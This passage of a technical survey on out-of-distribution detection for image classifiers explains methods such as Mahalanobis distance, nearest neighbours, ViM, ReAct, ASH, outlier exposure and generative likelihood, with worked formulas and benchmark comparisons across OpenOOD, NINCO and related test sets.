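Instead of asking how strongly an input activates the known classes, a detector can measure how far its features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat each class as a Gaussian cloud. The training images supply a centre μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features rise and fall together. For an image with features h, the OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

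score = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Take a network with two features, whose class centres are (5, 3) for car and (1, 6) for pedestrian. Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If an input differs from a centre by d₁ and d₂, the formula becomes

(d₁² + d₂² − 1.6·d₁·d₂) / 0.36

An input at (6, 4) is 1 above the car centre on both features and scores 0.4 / 0.36, or 1.1. An input at (6, 2) is 1 above on one feature and 1 below on the other, and scores 3.6 / 0.36, or 10. Both score over 100 when measured from the pedestrian centre. Both are also the same straight-line distance from the car centre, 1.41, but (6, 2) scores higher because the two features normally move together.

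Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian clouds by noting that features with this shape would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The converse doesn't follow, since a softmax classifier can also work well with features of other shapes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class for normality, and the test rejected it.

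The original Mahalanobis method altered the image slightly, as ODIN does, and combined distances from many layers using weights fitted on validation images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the last layer's distance alone caught 54.5% of the house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, while the full method caught 96.4%. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, report that researchers have since moved to using only the last layer's features, so "Mahalanobis" in a recent comparison usually means the simpler version. A variant called relative Mahalanobis, designed for near OOD inputs, also fits a single Gaussian to all the training images regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class. This largely cancels whatever makes an image unlike the training set in general, leaving a measure of how badly it fits each class.

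Nearest-neighbour detection drops the clouds altogether. Sun and colleagues divide every feature vector by its length, store the results for the training images, and use the distance from a new image to its k-th closest stored neighbour:

score = ‖z − z₍k₎‖, where z = h / |h|

Using the k-th nearest neighbour rather than the nearest keeps one odd training image from making a whole region look familiar. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. Keeping only a random 1% of the ImageNet features and lowering k to 10 changed the results very little. The smaller sample saves storage, since the full set has 2,048 numbers for each of more than a million images and takes up roughly 10 gigabytes.

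When feature vectors were not divided by their length, FPR95 was 61 percentage points higher in the ImageNet test. Familiar images had longer feature vectors in that network, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart, but both become (0.6, 0.8) after division.

Müller and Hein applied the same correction to the Mahalanobis distance in 2025, after noticing that the distance worked very well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. In the bad cases, the lengths of the feature vectors varied much more than they would in Gaussian clouds, both within classes and between them. Short vectors got low OOD scores whether or not the image was familiar. Plain single-colour images barely activate the network and so produce short vectors, which is why the uncorrected distance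 could accept them. Short vectors have the opposite effect on energy, where they produce small logits and a high score.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the centres, the covariance and the distance. The formula is otherwise the same. This change lowered average FPR95 in 41 of 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe that already kept the lengths regular, which supports the explanation. The method could detect unfamiliar images less well in a network where length reliably separates them from familiar ones, because it discards that information.

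### Combining or reshaping the signals

A final layer that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits must ignore at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space. An image can be highly unusual in those directions without any effect on its logits. Feature distances can pick this up, but some of them ignore which class the image resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching, combine the two kinds of evidence in three steps:

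1. From the training features, find the main directions along which they lie. For a new image, take the part of its feature vector outside those directions and measure its length, r.
2. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that αr is on average as large as the top logit on training images. This is the "virtual logit".
3. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The OOD score is the probability of the virtual class.

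With the earlier logits (8, 2, 1), a virtual logit of 5 gives the virtual class a probability of 5%. A virtual logit of 10 gives it 88%, although the classifier's own logits haven't changed. Replacing this probability p with log(p / (1 − p)) keeps the ranking the same and simplifies the score to αr + E(x), which is the energy score E(x) plus a penalty αr for features in unusual directions. The energy term also affects ViM's score, so the logits (2, −4, −5) give the virtual class a probability of 95% with a virtual logit of only 5.

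ReAct and ASH keep the scoring formula but change the features that go into it. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed in *ReAct* that unfamiliar images often produce a few very large activations (entries of the feature vector), which can raise a logit on their own. ReAct replaces each activation h_i with min(h_i, c) and recomputes the logits, usually for an energy score. The cutoff c is set so that 90% of activations on familiar images fall below it.

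Suppose the weights for "car" are 1, 1 and 2. An unfamiliar image with features (0.5, 0.8, 6.0) gets a car logit of 13.3, and a real car with features (0.9, 0.8, 1.1) gets 3.9. Clipping each feature at 1 changes the logits to 3.3 and 3.7, so the real car scores higher. Clipping also removes some useful signal, and it lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet network from 75.1% to 73.8%. The system can avoid this loss by using the clipped features only for the OOD score and the original features for the label.

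ASH (activation shaping) removes small activations instead of trimming large ones. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes pruning a large portion of an image's activations and lightly adjusting the rest. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) analyses a version that sets every activation below a chosen percentile of the image's activations to zero and multiplies the rest by exp(Q / Q_p), where Q is the sum of all the activations before pruning and Q_p is the sum of those that remain.

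ReAct suppresses large activations and ASH enlarges them, but the two are compatible because ASH's scaling factor is smaller for images with the pattern that ReAct targets, a few outsized activations. If the surviving activations hold half of an image's total, the factor is e², or 7.4. If a few outsized activations hold 80% of the total, it is e^1.25, or 3.5. Both methods rely on regularities in the activations of particular networks, which may not hold in others. Across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, many of them transformers, ASH accepted 91% of unfamiliar images on average.

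### Changing how the classifier learns

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on some unfamiliar images, so that it learns to be unsure about them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write its training loss as

loss = CE(f(x), y) + α · CE(f(x′), u)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match the target. For a familiar image x, the target is its label y. For an outlier x′, the target u gives every class the same probability. α sets the weight of the outlier term. If a three-class network gives an outlier probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the outlier term is 2.40. An even split gives 1.10, the lowest possible value. After training, plain softmax confidence can serve as the detector.

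Liu and colleagues also devised a version for energy, which adds a penalty whenever a familiar image's energy is above one margin or an outlier's is below another:

penalty = max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

With margins of −8 for familiar images and −3 for outliers, an outlier with an energy of −7 incurs a penalty of 16. Unlike the ordinary training loss, this loss fixes the overall level of the logits. The network was fine-tuned for ten passes through the training data, with outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images.

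*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that a perfectly trained network of this kind ranks inputs in the same order as a two-way classifier that has learned to separate the familiar training images from the outliers. The method therefore still depends on its outlier collection, even with the energy formula. How it ranks inputs unlike either set depends on how the network happens to generalise.

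An extra "unknown" class makes this two-way distinction explicit. The developer gives the network K + 1 outputs, labels all the outliers with the last one, and uses its probability as the OOD score. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

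Ensembles, whose networks start from different random weights, need no outliers. The entropy of their average prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

H is entropy, measured here in bits, so that an even choice between two classes counts as 1. The average entropy of the separate predictions is the aleatoric uncertainty, which is meant to capture ambiguity in the image itself. The mutual information, the part due to disagreement, is the epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to capture what the training data left undecided. Two networks choosing between "car" and "cyclist" can produce the same even average in quite different ways:

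| Probability of "car" from each network | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A blurred shape that could be either a car or a cyclist should resemble the top row. An unfamiliar object should resemble the bottom row if the networks extrapolate differently. Using the epistemic part as the OOD score would then flag the unfamiliar object but not the blurred shape. But training doesn't force the networks to disagree about unfamiliar objects. If both call a tiger "person" with full confidence, every entry in its row is zero.

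### Models of the images themselves

A more direct approach is to train a generative model to estimate p(x), the probability density of an image, and use −log p(x) as the OOD score. Images unlike the training set ought to have low density and so high scores. Normalising flows such as Glow and autoregressive models such as PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, compute this density. This approach needs no classifier or labels.

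Generative models often don't assign lower likelihood to novel inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that a model trained on one image dataset can assign higher likelihood to images from a different one. In the best-known example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs themselves.

A toy model shows how this can happen without any error in the model. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each number, after rescaling, independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

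log p(x) = −½ Σ x_i² + constant

The most likely single image under this distribution is a uniform grey, with every value at 0, but a random sample almost never looks like that. A sample's sum of squares averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Density is highest at the centre, but the region near the centre is so small that it contains almost none of the probability. If a second dataset has half the contrast, its images have sums of squares around 768. The correct model of the first dataset then assigns every image in the second a higher log-likelihood than a typical image from the first, by about (3,072 − 768) / 2, or 1,152.

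Real image models are far more complicated, but smoothness has a similar effect. Whatever a smooth image shows, its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, so the model assigns the image a high likelihood. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise attribute the misranking to likelihood's sensitivity to low-level statistics.

One proposed repair, a typicality test, flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. In the toy model, a low-contrast image with a sum of squares of 768 is 29 standard deviations from the average, so the test catches it. But a chequerboard whose values are all 1 or −1 has a sum of squares exactly equal to the average, 3,072, and passes. Other repairs try to cancel the effect of smoothness. A likelihood ratio compares the model's likelihood with that of a second model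 that captures only general image statistics, and a complexity correction adjusts for how far the image file can be compressed.

Reconstruction methods use restoration error instead of likelihood. A network trained on familiar images compresses or corrupts the input x and then reconstructs it as r(x), and the OOD score is the size of the error, ‖x − r(x)‖. Recent versions use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step. The detector adds noise to the image, uses the model to remove it, and compares the result with the original. The model should alter an unfamiliar object, provided there is enough noise to hide it but not so much that familiar objects change too. Jaziri and colleagues' method, DISC, keeps several similarity measures from many noise levels instead of combining them into one number. They use these measures to try to identify the kind of shift as well as detect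 it.

### Comparing images with words

Foundation models let a detector work from class names alone. CLIP, a widely used image-text model from OpenAI, has one network for images and another for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce vectors pointing in similar directions. To classify a picture, CLIP encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a car" for each class and finds the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

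Maximum concept matching (MCM), a method for CLIP that *In or Out?* (2023) includes in its comparison, turns these similarities into an OOD score by applying softmax:

score = 1 − max_c [exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)]

where s_c is the similarity to class c. If a picture's similarities to car, pedestrian and cyclist are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20, the largest probability is 35.4%. For a picture of a sofa with similarities of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20 it is 33.6%, barely above the minimum of one third. Cosines differ so little that softmax here behaves as it does at a high temperature, much as in ODIN. Like any softmax, it also misses a drop that is the same for every class.

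One remedy is to add names from outside the label set, such as "sofa" and "horse", and treat any probability assigned to them as evidence of novelty. This resembles adding an unknown class but needs words instead of pictures. It still depends on the added names including something close to what appears. CLIP may have seen thousands of sofas in training, so the score indicates whether a picture fits the listed names, not whether its contents are new to the network.

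A foundation model can also supply better features for the methods already described. In 2025, Müller and Hein applied Mahalanobis++ to ImageNet classifiers built on CLIP and on SigLIP, another image-text model. Li and colleagues tested logit scores, Mahalanobis distances and ViM on DINOv2, a self-supervised model. Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled images, for example by producing matching features for different crops of the same picture. They have no text encoder for comparing images with class names, so a detector still needs example images of the familiar classes.

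### What the detectors need and what they cost

| Detector | Needs beyond the trained classifier | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, energy | Nothing | Almost none |
| ODIN | A tuned temperature and step size | One backward pass and a second forward pass |
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | Class centres and covariance from training features | A distance to every class centre |
| Nearest neighbours | Stored training features | A search through them |
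| ViM | Main feature directions and α from training data | About as much as the final layer |
| ReAct, ASH | A chosen percentile | Editing the features and recomputing the logits |
| Outlier exposure, unknown class | Outlier images and new training | Almost none |
| Ensemble | Several trained networks | A full pass for each network |
| Density, reconstruction | A separate generative model | One pass, or many for diffusion |
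| Image-text comparison | Class names and a foundation model, but no trained classifier | A pass through the foundation model |

In their nearest-neighbour paper, Sun and colleagues timed several detectors on an ImageNet network. Softmax confidence and energy each took 7.04 milliseconds per image, almost all of it spent running the network. Nearest neighbours took 10.31 milliseconds with all the training features and 7.04 with 1% of them, while Mahalanobis took 35.83. They list ODIN at 7.05 milliseconds, which is too short to include the backward pass and second forward pass its perturbation requires, so they probably left the perturbation out.

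Run time may matter less when choosing a detector than the shape of the network's features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each class's features cluster and how well the clusters line up with the final layer's weights. They used these measurements from one network design to train a model that predicts a shortlist of good detectors for another design, without using any unfamiliar images from the new network. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 51% to 84%. This reduction was calculated using the best detector on each shortlist, which a developer would still have to identify.

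## How well do the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images?

Most detectors do well when the unfamiliar images look nothing like the training set and much worse when they resemble it. Researchers usually test them by taking a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class version of ImageNet, and showing it photographs from other collections. Results vary a great deal with the collection, and several popular ones contain many images of classes the classifier was trained on.

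### Near and far images in OpenOOD

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The near sets were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1K, they used a larger network, ResNet-50. The near sets were SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet-21K categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-checked images. The far sets were iNaturalist (wild plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). The table gives the average AUROC for each group.

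| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Maximum logit | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
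| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH is the best of these on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, it beats softmax confidence by 0.11 for far images but only 0.02 for near ones, where it still ranks about 22% of pairs wrongly. Zhang and colleagues' best near result was 0.82, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training image.

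For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.95 on near images and 0.96 on far ones. Part of the near result probably comes from the choice of outliers, which resembled Tiny ImageNet in style although they shared no classes with the test sets. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.80 to 0.88 on near images and from 0.78 to 0.81 on far ones. Nearest neighbours did slightly better on the far images without any outliers. Zhang and colleagues give no ImageNet-1K result for outlier exposure, because outliers that do not overlap with the test sets are hard to find.

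### Known objects in the "unfamiliar" sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, who introduced the NINCO test set in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet-1K. Many of these supposedly unfamiliar images showed an object from one of the thousand classes used in training.

| Test set | Images showing a trained class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
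| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the labels. Places has a "hayfield" category, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. In other cases the picture contains a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky".

These mistakes penalise good classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer (ViT) recognised oranges in the background with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect novelty. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which was counted as a detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis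 distance. The contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse and the difference between them look smaller.

OpenOOD's near score for ImageNet-1K is the average of the AUROCs on SSB-hard and NINCO. If a detector ranked every truly unfamiliar image correctly but scored the contaminated 41.6% of SSB-hard like any other familiar images, its AUROC on SSB-hard would be about 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or 0.79. Even with a perfect result on NINCO, its near score would be about 0.90. ASH's 0.78 is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks, though still well short of it.

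Some classes remain difficult even in a cleaned test set. On NINCO, the best combination overall was Mahalanobis distance with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as familiar, often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The photographs contain enough information to identify the seals, since a ViT classifier for ImageNet-21K, which has a "fur seal" class, labelled 92% of them correctly.

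Some detectors also failed on images that should be easy to reject. With a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image as familiar, while softmax confidence rejected them all. A blocked lens or a broken camera could produce such images. Müller and Hein's later correction for feature length addresses the likely cause, but the result shows that a detector can perform well on average and still miss an obvious fault.

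### When known objects look different

The standard OpenOOD test uses clean ImageNet photographs as its familiar images. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that adds distorted photographs, artistic renditions and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, all of classes the model was trained on. On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61 for near-OOD images and from 0.85 to 0.72 for far-OOD images. For most detectors, the near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10. They often gave a distorted picture of a known object a higher OOD score than a clear picture of an unknown one.

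This may be less of a fault than it seems, because the classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, compared with 76% of the original. If the classifier calls a blurred dog a cat, a developer might want a warning, but the test counts that warning as a false alarm.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the response to new content from the response to new appearance. They drew their unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same process as ImageNet-1K. They removed all living things and every category above or below a trained class in the label hierarchy, then spent 26 hours checking the rest, to avoid the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in similar sets. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

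They compared these images with ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the training classes. They matched groups of images from the two sets by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, measured in the features of a separate network. At similar distances, newer detectors such as energy, ViM and ReAct were better at separating renditions of known objects from ordinary ImageNet images than at separating new objects from them. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the predicted label unchanged but lowered the image's familiarity ranking by 38% under ViM and 40% under ReAct.

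Across nine detectors and 13 networks, the newer methods were only slightly better than softmax confidence at finding new classes. The matching depends on one network's measure of distance, so a different network might pair the images differently. Leaving out living things also removes many of the closest lookalikes, such as the seals and spiders that were hardest in NINCO, so unusually difficult species don't explain the small gains.

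### Larger models and what they have already seen

Pretraining on more data usually helps. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better on NINCO than networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, particularly with detectors that use the networks' features. But ImageNet-21K includes the 980 categories in SSB-hard, so a network pretrained on it may have been trained on labelled examples of the classes meant to be unfamiliar in that benchmark. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for a similar effect in NINCO and found that pretraining did not help noticeably more on the classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K. This suggests that better features in general explain most of the gain on NINCO.

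Detection also depends on the type of pretraining. Several networks that started from CLIP and were then fine-tuned were among the most accurate classifiers in the NINCO study but were surprisingly poor at detecting unfamiliar images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier on top of DINOv2's features beat a conventionally trained network of the same design in every comparison. CLIP, used without ImageNet training, was clearly better only on far images.

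Later work has had similar success without adapting the features to the task. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that untuned DINOv2 features outperformed earlier methods for ImageNet-1K, and that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K made the results worse on three of four test sets. Fine-tuning may discard features that aren't needed to tell the thousand classes apart. Two of the paper's test sources, Places and Textures, are heavily contaminated, so its exact margins are somewhat uncertain. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied Mahalanobis distance to features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without using class labels. The largest version it lists had an average AUROC of 0.994 across nine pairs of datasets and a minimum of 0.970.

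Those scores come from telling one dataset from another, so they don't show that the problem is nearly solved. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found unfamiliar images inside ImageNet-1K's own validation set. An earlier relabelling project could not assign 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images to any trained class. Annotators re-examined these images and agreed that 655 showed something identifiable from outside the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". Another 962 did contain a trained class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

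Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised networks with 21 detectors each. With the best detector for each network, FPR95 ranged from 64.4% for a classifier built on the largest DINOv3 model to 80.2% for ResNet-50. They also tested eight image-text models, and no combination of model and detector got below 51%. For EVA02-L, another large pretrained network, the lowest FPR95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, which implies roughly 17% to 21% on NINCO.

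The new set is hard partly because human checkers originally accepted each of its images as an example of a trained class. The images are therefore convincing lookalikes, and an average stream of novel objects would be easier. With only 655 images, a figure such as 64.4% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But the set's familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same source, which removes an advantage that detectors have on other test sets.

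DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion. Collections that large must include nearly all everyday objects, and they may include the test photographs too, since ImageNet's pictures came from the web. As with CLIP, a detector built on such a model therefore tests whether an image fits the chosen classes. These results don't show how well it would handle an object that was also missing from pretraining. Even after such extensive pretraining, the DINOv3 detector accepted nearly two thirds of the lookalikes.

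### Counting the classifier's own mistakes

These tests all measure how well a score detects unfamiliar images, but a user who wants to reject wrong answers also needs to catch mistakes on familiar ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared detectors on this broader task in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They used six image datasets, including house numbers, tissue samples and camera-trap photographs of animals. Their tests covered familiar images, distorted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes, but only the CIFAR-100 classifiers were tested on all four.

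The main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The evaluator ranks the images by confidence, highest first, accepts them one at a time, and calculates the error rate among the accepted images after each one. An image from a new class always counts as an error. The AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better. If the first four answers are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 14.6%.

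The table gives their results for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Distorted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 25.3% | 22.2% |
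| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

Softmax confidence was best in the first three rows, where the trained labels still apply, and Mahalanobis or maximum logit was best in the last three. Over all the datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no specialised method that beat softmax confidence across the full range of failures. The softmax figures include a version averaged over dropout runs, which was sometimes better than the plain one.

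The paper concludes that OOD methods are useful mainly for new classes from a very different source. Its results for Mahalanobis distance are slightly better than this suggests, because the method also beat plain softmax confidence on similar new classes for the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house-number transformers. However, it did much worse on new animal species in camera-trap photographs (36.0% against 26.7%). The tests with new classes left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so the last three rows do not measure whether a detector catches those errors.

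Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical problem that can make softmax confidence look less useful than it is. 32-bit arithmetic rounds confidences extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so many images tie. For a CIFAR-10 transformer, this rounding affected 82% of cases and lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.95 to 0.86. Published comparisons that use 32-bit softmax may therefore understate the baseline's performance, especially for very accurate networks.

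Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that a detector can do better on the usual novelty test while becoming less useful for rejecting bad answers. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it with nine sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and noise. They measured how well each score separated familiar images the network classified correctly from those it misclassified and from unfamiliar images.

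| Score | AUROC, correct against wrong | AUROC, correct against unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Energy | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| ViM | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| SIRC | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The usual novelty test groups familiar images that the classifier mislabels with those it labels correctly. A score can therefore do better on the test by rating the mislabelled images as more familiar, without getting any better at detecting new objects. Xia and Bouganis found that this accounted for most of the apparent improvement from the energy and ViM scores. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky reached the same conclusion about newer detectors on earlier benchmarks.

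SIRC, their own method, starts from softmax confidence and adds evidence from the features only when those features are very unusual. One version uses r, the length that ViM measures outside the main feature directions. If r has mean m and standard deviation s on familiar images, and p is the softmax confidence, the OOD score is

score = (1 − p) · (1 + exp((r − m − 3s) / s))

For an image with a typical residual, the second factor is 1.05, so the score is almost the same as one minus the confidence. If the residual is five standard deviations above the mean, the factor is 8.4. An image with that residual and 95% confidence gets a score of 0.42, the same as an image with a typical residual and 60% confidence. But an image with exactly 100% confidence gets a score of zero however unusual its features are, so SIRC can't correct complete overconfidence.

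The best score also depends on how common unfamiliar images are and how serious errors on them are compared with ordinary mistakes. When ordinary mistakes mattered most, plain softmax confidence was best. As unfamiliar images mattered more, SIRC improved on softmax most consistently. Energy and ViM could be much better than softmax when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training set, but were always worse when those images were similar to it.

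### Do the rankings carry over?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern in these conflicting rankings. They tested 20 scores on a convolutional network and a fine-tuned vision transformer, using four sets of small images and three ways of training the convolutional network. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training set in CLIP's features. They treated detectors as tied when their differences were not statistically significant.

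Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar images, as Jaeger and colleagues also found. For the convolutional network, energy and maximum logit did best on unfamiliar images that were similar to the familiar ones, while scores based on the arrangement of the features did best on less similar images. For the transformer, no score was consistently best on similar images. On less similar ones, the best scores mostly measured how poorly the main feature directions could reconstruct an image's features. Changing the training method also changed which scores did best in some cases. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network learns matter more than the design of the score, though they did not test large datasets or self-supervised models.

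Results on specialised images also depend on the task. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) trained nine network designs to recognise 54 categories of plankton from a bay in southern China. The unfamiliar images came from 26 related categories, 12 kinds of bubbles, fragments and particles, and seven standard datasets of unrelated pictures. They tested 22 detectors, and AUROCs for some of them appear below.

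| Detector | Related plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Energy | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ASH | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

ViM performed best overall. ASH, which led on far images for ImageNet-1K, did poorly on unrelated pictures. Softmax confidence did better on related plankton than on unrelated pictures, the reverse of the usual order. Even ViM accepted 23% of the related plankton at the 95% threshold. Han and colleagues report each detector with whichever network gave it the best test results, so results would probably be somewhat worse if the network had to be chosen in advance.

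Softmax confidence did much worse in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), which fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The network reached a balanced accuracy of 93%, but its softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 0.48 for separating leaves from cars and 0.42 for separating leaves from flowers. Both are worse than guessing, and the network tended to be more confident about a flower than about a leaf. Using energy instead barely changed the results, giving 0.52 for cars and 0.40 for flowers.

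Training with outliers made a large difference. When Shah fine-tuned the network with the energy penalty and 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, the AUROC rose to 0.94 on cars and 0.95 on flowers, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Adding an "unknown" class trained on the same outliers gave an AUROC of 1.00 on both. Shah treats the unknown class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison, although the energy method used the same images. The task was also easier than it might appear, because all the familiar images are photographs of apple leaves, and a network trained with varied outliers can succeed by learning to recognise such photographs in general. None of the three test sets contained a new leaf disease or the leaves of another crop, which are more likely than cars to appear in a grower's photographs.

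## What do the scores measure, if not novelty?

Scores computed from the logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits an input, while scores computed from the features measure how unusual those features are compared with the training images'. Li and colleagues argue that neither estimates whether the input came from a different distribution, and that better formulas cannot fix this, because training a classifier to tell its own classes apart doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else. For example, a network trained only on cars and trucks may never have learned to tell a dog from either, even though the difference is easy to see.

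### Features the classifier never needed

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of its test images correctly. But the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur and legs are presumably enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network never needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it did real trucks.

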